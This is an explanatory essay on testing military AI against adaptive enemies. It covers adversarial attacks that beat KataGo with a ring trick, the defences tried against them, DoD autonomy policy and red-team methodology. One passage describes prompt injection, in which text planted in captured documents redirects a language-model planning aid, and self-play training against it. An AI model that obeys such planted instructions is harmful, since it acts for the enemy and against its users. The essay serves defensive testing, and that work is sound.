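*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) used this approach against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The enemy players in the RAID games did not know whether they faced software, but this attacker trained against a fixed copy of KataGo. It could get the neural network's evaluation of any position, though it could not see the network's parameters. When the attacker looked ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies, including its mistakes, instead of assuming perfect play.

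The attacker beat KataGo in 97% of games. When KataGo played without looking ahead, at about the level of a top-100 European professional, the attacker won all 1,000 games, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and captured the ring because KataGo did not recognise the danger in time. The attacker is a weak Go player that amateurs beat easily, according to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025). People can also learn the trick and use it against KataGo.

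Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first, which KataGo's developers had already tried, was to start a small share of its practice games from positions that contained such rings. The second was nine rounds in which an attacker searched for a winning method and KataGo then trained against it. The third was a new Go program built on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's design. Tseng and colleagues then trained new attackers against each program. The table also gives the number of positions a program examines before each move, because Go programs usually play better when they examine more.

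| Program under attack | Attacker | Positions examined per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | Retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | New method without rings | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024, more such training | Retrained | 65,536 | 56% |
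| KataGo after nine rounds | From the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences worked well against attacks the programs had already faced. Training KataGo on ring positions stopped the original attacker from winning at all. But attackers could win again with only modest changes. Most still used rings, with a different size or different stones inside. A person could handle all of these about equally easily, but KataGo had not learned to handle rings in general. The attack without rings led KataGo to give up two stones as if it could then recapture one, though a rule against repeating positions forbade the recapture.

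Attacking also took little computing power. The attacker trained separately against the nine-round program used less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into its victim. However, the defences did make the program harder to exploit. That attacker won 81% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move and hardly any when it examined 4,096. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes an earlier test in which a retrained attacker won 47% of 400 games against a partly defended KataGo, but only seven of 40 when KataGo examined 100,000 positions per move. The researchers thought that with much more training of this kind, exploiting KataGo might eventually take too much computing power to be practical.

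Go should be an easy case for the defender, because both players see the whole board and the attacker can make only legal moves. A defender on a battlefield has neither advantage. However, an enemy there usually can't practise against the defender's software the way the Go attackers did, unless he captures a copy.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness. A program that meets only opponents that play as it does may never see the positions it misjudges. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or using methods that directly seek a strategy that is hard to exploit. Programs using such methods have beaten professional poker players, and the methods have scaled to Stratego, a board game in which players hide the identity of their pieces and can bluff. These results show that programs can handle hidden information and bluffing when the rules fix what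 each side can do.

### New networks and language models

KataGo has continued to improve, and its training page lists strong new networks from March and April 2026, but the page gives no results against ring attacks. Its ratings come from games between KataGo networks, so they don't measure how much a determined attacker could gain. KataGo has also released networks based on transformers. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* claims that they make fewer mistakes in complicated fights, although the company sells Go analysis that uses them. Changing to a transformer did not remove the weakness in 2024, which gives some reason for caution, though Tseng and colleagues did not rule out that a much deeper transformer might. To find out whether the new networks still have the weakness, someone would have to train new attackers against them.

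Researchers now also use self-play to train language models to resist prompt injection, in which planted text gives a model instructions that its user never gave. In *GPT-Red* (2026), an attacking model plants such text in the material that a defending model reads. A military planning aid built on a language model could face this attack whenever it read an intercepted message or a captured document, because the enemy might have written the text to manipulate it.

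The defending models became steadily better at resisting attacks they had not trained on, and those trained against learning attackers improved fastest and finished strongest. Some attacks that beat one defender failed against others, which *GPT-Red* interprets as a sign that the attacker had adapted to its opponent's behaviour. But many attackers settled on a narrow class of tricks, and a defender that trains only against those gets little practice against an enemy who tries something else.

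## Can tests show that a system will hold against an adaptive enemy?

Training against an attacker can make a program harder to beat, but an army that buys the program still has to decide whether it is ready for combat, usually by relying on tests. Tests can give good evidence about random hazards, because a worn bearing fails in much the same way on a test range as at the front. But an enemy can learn what the tests covered and try something else.

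### What a thousand successful trials prove

Suppose a drone completes 1,000 independent trial flights without a failure. If its true chance of failure on each flight is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. Testers who want 95% confidence look for the value of *p* at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, hence p ≈ 0.003

If a drone completes 1,000 test flights without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than about 0.3% of flights. For *n* flights without a failure, the limit is roughly 3 ÷ *n*, so ruling out a failure rate above one in a million would take about three million such flights.

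This calculation assumes that flights in service will resemble the trials. Suppose the drone's software can meet a million different scenes, all equally common in the trials, and misjudges ten of them. Its failure rate is one in 100,000, and it has a 99% chance of passing all 1,000 trials. But an enemy who finds one of those ten scenes can arrange it in front of every drone, which raises the failure rate to 100%. Finding one by trying scenes at random would take about 100,000 attempts on average. He could not make that many against drones in flight, but a computer testing ten scenes a second on a captured copy of the software would need less than three hours.

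The army can still use the trials to estimate the highest possible failure rate if there is a limit to what the enemy can arrange. If he can make any scene at most *k* times as common as it was in the trials, he can raise the failure rate at most *k* times. For example, if the failure rate under trial conditions is at most 0.3% and *k* is ten, the drone will fail on at most 3% of flights. Once *k* is above about 330, the calculated limit exceeds 100%, so the army can't use it to rule out any failure rate. An enemy who can show the drone the same one-in-a-million scene on every flight has a *k* of a million.

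### What American policy requires

American policy has required more than reliability since 2012. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), usually called Directive 3000.09, said that testing, training and doctrine would "ensure" that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons worked as anticipated "against adaptive adversaries". *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced it, requires the same measures to provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapons will work as anticipated against adversaries "taking realistic and practicable countermeasures".

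In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original directive, calls "sufficient confidence" a softer requirement than "ensure". Testers can also meet the new requirement, whereas no number of tests can guarantee how a weapon will perform against someone who is still inventing ways to defeat it. The directive does not say how much confidence is sufficient, but it does say that the standard of testing should match the possible consequences of attacking the wrong target or of outsiders interfering with the weapon. A long-range missile should therefore need stronger evidence than a short-range jammer. The change is incomplete, because the directive's section on testing still gives its purpose as "to ensure" that weapons work against adaptive adversaries.

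Scharre does not comment on the phrase about countermeasures, but it matters for testing. For worst-case design, it limits the enemy responses that testers have to consider, so they can leave out a printed pattern the size of a football field, for example. Because the phrase names countermeasures, it also makes it harder to approve a weapon after tests against an opponent who only moves and shoots.

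Someone has to decide what is practicable, and that judgment can be wrong. In 2022, a team testing a radio jammer might have dismissed attack drones that trail kilometres of cable as impractical, but such drones later became common in Ukraine.

Both versions of the directive define failure to include the effects of jamming, spoofing and decoys as well as malfunctions and coding errors. A weapon that fires at a decoy has therefore failed, and its manufacturer can't excuse the result by blaming the enemy. But a single failure rate that combines all these causes can mislead. Suppose testers playing the enemy interfere in 50 of a weapon's 1,000 trials. If the weapon fails in 40 of those 50 and in none of the others, its overall failure rate is 4%, but its failure rate under attack is 80%. The overall rate depends mainly on how often the testers chose to interfere, so they should report the failure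 rate under attack separately.

The 2023 text adds that minimising failure means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission. Scharre takes this to mean that the Pentagon does not expect zero failures.

The directive applies only to weapons and excludes unarmed vehicles and cyber capabilities. Its clause about adaptive adversaries therefore does not cover a driverless supply convoy, a surveillance drone or Kott's cyber-defence agent, although an enemy would try to deceive each of them. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. This would make it harder for an army to test a missile thoroughly but overlook the software that directs it.

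Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before they enter service, and they must check that the tests took account of possible enemy actions. Weapons that defend bases and ships under an operator's supervision do not need this approval, though the testing rules still apply to them. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the approval for other weapons when there is an urgent military need, which Scharre describes as an escape clause. The waiver does not mention the testing rules, but it removes the senior officials' check on whether they were followed.

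### The revision ordered in 2026

*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The update was still pending on 24 July, when Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) discussed what it should contain. It is unclear whether the Pentagon had issued a new text by December 2026, and so whether the clause about adaptive adversaries has survived. The 2023 wording applies until a new text replaces it.

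The memorandum does not protect the clause or order its removal. It requires AI systems to be reliable and robust. It defines reliability as performing without failure "under given conditions", and robustness as maintaining performance in a variety of circumstances, including ones the designers did not intend. Neither definition mentions an enemy who chooses the circumstances. A drone that has flown in every kind of weather could count as robust and still attack the same decoy every time.

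The memorandum does say elsewhere that no adversary should be able to disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on, and that agencies should ensure this through "contractual clauses or other means". A contract can stop a supplier from switching a system off, but it can't prevent an enemy from jamming it.

The memorandum also gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing AI systems, and called for plans for a national-security test range if Congress provides the money. Standard methods would make weapons easier to compare, but an enemy who obtained them could learn which tricks every American weapon has already been tested against.

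In a letter to the Pentagon about the planned update, US senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis. He also warned that foreign adversaries have a reason to manipulate hastily fielded American autonomous weapons into causing serious accidents, because an ally might respond by withdrawing the use of its bases or airspace. An enemy might therefore gain more from tricking one drone into killing an ally's soldiers than from hiding 100 launchers. A test that only counts the launchers a drone finds would not measure this risk.

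The Pentagon has disclosed very little about how it applies the directive or which weapons have gone through review, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that a bill before Congress would write some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to tell Congress about incidents and safety tests.

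### How to run a test with an enemy in it

To test a system against an adaptive enemy, an army needs a red team, a group of testers who play the enemy and search for ways to make the system fail. The result means little unless the testers also state what kind of enemy they were playing. Their description should cover what he wants, what he can spend, how close he can get and what he knows about the system. Knowledge is often the hardest of these to judge, because it can change overnight if he recovers a wreck. Testers can deal with this by repeating the test under several assumptions:

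| What the enemy has | What the red team receives |
|---|---|
| Observations of the drone in action | Video and public documents |
| A wreck | The hardware and any files he could read |
| A working copy of the software | Unlimited trials on that copy |

Suppose the red team defeats the drone in 5% of trials using only video, 20% using a wreck and 70% using a copy of the software. Reporting these figures separately would show that the drone works well until the enemy obtains its software, which a single average would hide. A commander could then keep the drone away from places where it might land intact, and the designers would know that encrypting the software deserves priority.

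The red team also has to be free to change its methods when it sees how the system behaves. A scripted test is closer to a random hazard because the script does not respond to the system. If a scout vehicle stops whenever it sees a box, a scripted team may note the delay and move on, while a free team will start using boxes to stop it. Tests without a live opponent can be even more misleading. CADET's plans did well with officers who read them, but nobody tried to defeat the plans.

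After each fix, the red team should repeat the old attacks and search for new ones. If KataGo's designers had tested their fix only against the original attacker, they would have wrongly concluded that the weakness was gone.

Two teams that search separately can give a rough idea of how many flaws remain. Suppose an Army team finds 12 flaws in a drone and a university team finds ten, four of which are also on the Army's list. The university team has found a third of the Army's flaws. If it was equally likely to find any flaw, it has found about a third of all of them, which makes the total about 30:

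12 × 10 ÷ 4 = 30

The two teams have found 18 different flaws between them, so about 12 remain. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws, which increases the overlap between their lists and lowers the estimate. The estimate also counts every flaw equally, though an enemy needs only one that works.

The red team should attack the whole system, not just its trained model. A model that fails on altered pictures in a laboratory may be safe in the field, as one was at higher altitudes in RAND's desert test. Even if the model passes every test, the enemy can still jam the radio, mislead the operator or exploit the rule for what the drone does when it loses contact.

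The 2023 directive requires several of these tests, including repeated cyber tests, realistic operational tests, and confirmation that testers can quickly reprogram the weapon's software with new data. But it also says tests should verify that the AI is robust "according to design requirements". If those requirements don't mention decoys, a model could pass this part without being tested against one, and any weakness against decoys might appear only in the operational tests.

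SABER, the DARPA programme that followed GARD, aims to build a red team for AI on the battlefield. The team would combine physical deception, attacks on trained models, cyberattacks and electronic warfare in operational exercises. GARD worked mostly on defences and tools for testing them, while SABER addresses the lack of people with the skills and equipment to attack a complete system. The programme had no results yet when Nathaniel Bastian introduced it in March 2025.

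### Can a red team match a real enemy?

A red team may have a few weeks and a small budget, while an enemy may have years and many people whose lives depend on finding a flaw. Its failure to find one is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose ten similar red teams work separately on a drone for a month each, and none of them finds a way to defeat it. If *p* is the chance that such a team succeeds, the formula for the trial flights gives:

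(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05, hence p ≈ 0.26

Another team of the same kind could still have a 26% chance of succeeding. A team might fly the drone 1,000 times during its month, but those flights are all part of one group's search, so they don't count as 1,000 independent attempts to outwit it.

The gap in time can be even more important. Suppose red teams discover successful tricks at a steady average rate. If they find none in *T* weeks of work, the rate is below about 3 ÷ T a week, with 95% confidence. An enemy with the same skill who works for *t* weeks then has a chance of success of at most:

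1 − e^(−3t/T)

If the red team works for ten weeks and the enemy for a year, this limit on the enemy's chance of success is practically 100%, so the test gives almost no information about whether the enemy will succeed. Lowering the limit to 10% would take about 1,480 weeks of testing, or more than 28 teams working for a year. The actual situation may be somewhat better, because teams usually find the easiest tricks early and make slower progress later.

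The army can make up for some of the missing time by telling its red team more than the enemy is likely to know. Testers with the source code, the training data and a copy of the model can find in days what an outsider might need months to discover. The attackers that beat KataGo had a similar advantage, because they could practise against the program itself. If the red team can't defeat the system even with this help, the army has more reason to trust it. If the red team does defeat it, the designers have to work out whether a real enemy could do the same without the help.

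Testers who have extra information about a system can still fail to think of what an enemy would try. The Marines who somersaulted past a detector succeeded because its training had not covered that behavior. Engineers who know how a detector works may spend their time on subtle changes to images and never think of somersaults. An army can reduce this problem by including soldiers, hackers and people with experience of the enemy's methods among its testers, but they will still share some assumptions about what a sensible opponent would do.

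Red teams also need to be free to report bad news. Under the 2023 directive, the Pentagon's operational test office evaluates the weapons it oversees. The Pentagon now plans an Autonomous Warfare Command, through Project Agincourt, to speed up the use of drones and robots. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, one task force is expected to handle operational testing, training and deployment, and a Senate bill for a similar command would give that command authority over its own operational tests. Putting testers close to users could make tests more realistic and fixes faster. But a command meant to field drones quickly has less reason to look hard for flaws that would delay them.

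### When test results go out of date

Even an excellent red team can test a system only against the attacks it can think of at the time. A bearing that passed a fatigue test last year will probably pass again, but a drone that resisted every form of jamming known last year may be useless against a new one, even if the drone hasn't changed.

To address this, the 2023 directive requires the service that owns a weapon to monitor it for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more tests. Officials must check that this monitoring is in place before the weapon enters service. But monitoring takes time to reveal a problem. Suppose a drone normally fails on 5% of its missions, and a new countermeasure raises this to 20%. If its unit suspends flights after four or more failures in 20 missions, it will do so needlessly in only 1.6% of such periods, but it will miss the countermeasure in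 41% of them and keep flying the drone. These figures assume that the unit knows which missions failed, and it may not when the drone has flown past a well-hidden launcher.

The Pentagon may also fail to monitor some systems. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten military AI projects, including some that identify targets. Officials from three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The ten were a small share of the more than 300 AI projects the Pentagon was building, and some were at an early stage. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the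 office promoting responsible AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's responsible AI plan were unfinished in April.

Retesting after changes is the other main safeguard. The 2012 directive required new tests whenever someone altered a weapon's software after its initial operational tests. The 2023 version adds that a modified weapon needs fresh approval from senior officials if the countermeasures they expect have become substantially different. Scharre considers this rule particularly important. Read literally, however, it does not require new approval when the enemy changes his methods but the weapon stays the same. The army then depends on its monitoring to show that the old tests no longer apply.

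A September 2026 memorandum from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on counter-drone systems bars the armed services from repeating a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a "material change" creates new risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The services must also accept one another's test results for commanders who face the same threat. This avoids wasteful repetition when the danger is a faulty battery, but it works against an enemy only if officials treat new enemy tactics as a material change, even if the equipment is the same. The memorandum also allows time-limited approvals, which suit adversarial tests because someone must review the evidence again when they expire.

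Retesting conflicts with the need for speed. If engineers can write a fix in 10 days but testing it takes another 20, the enemy's countermeasure works for a month. If they skip the tests, the fix might make the drone attack friendly vehicles. As a compromise, they can run a short set of automatic checks for the most dangerous failures before sending out the update, and let the red team continue its search afterwards. Until the search is complete, commanders can limit the updated drone to areas without civilians or friendly troops.

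Limits on use can also keep a weapon within the conditions that the tests covered. A drone that a red team has tested with decoys but not with spoofed satellite signals might be allowed to fly only where it has another way to find its position. The directive's limits on time and area reduce the harm from a trick that the testers missed, although an enemy can try to use the trick inside the permitted area.

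Project Agincourt would place more weight on performance in the field. In an October 2026 letter, its leaders wrote that the Pentagon would use competitions, exercises and combat to decide which systems to expand or cut, and that new systems would not be "declared ready on paper", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Combat has the advantage of including the real enemy, but he decides when to reveal what he has learned. If he finds a flaw while the army is trying out its first 50 drones, he may do better to let them succeed and wait until it has bought 5,000.
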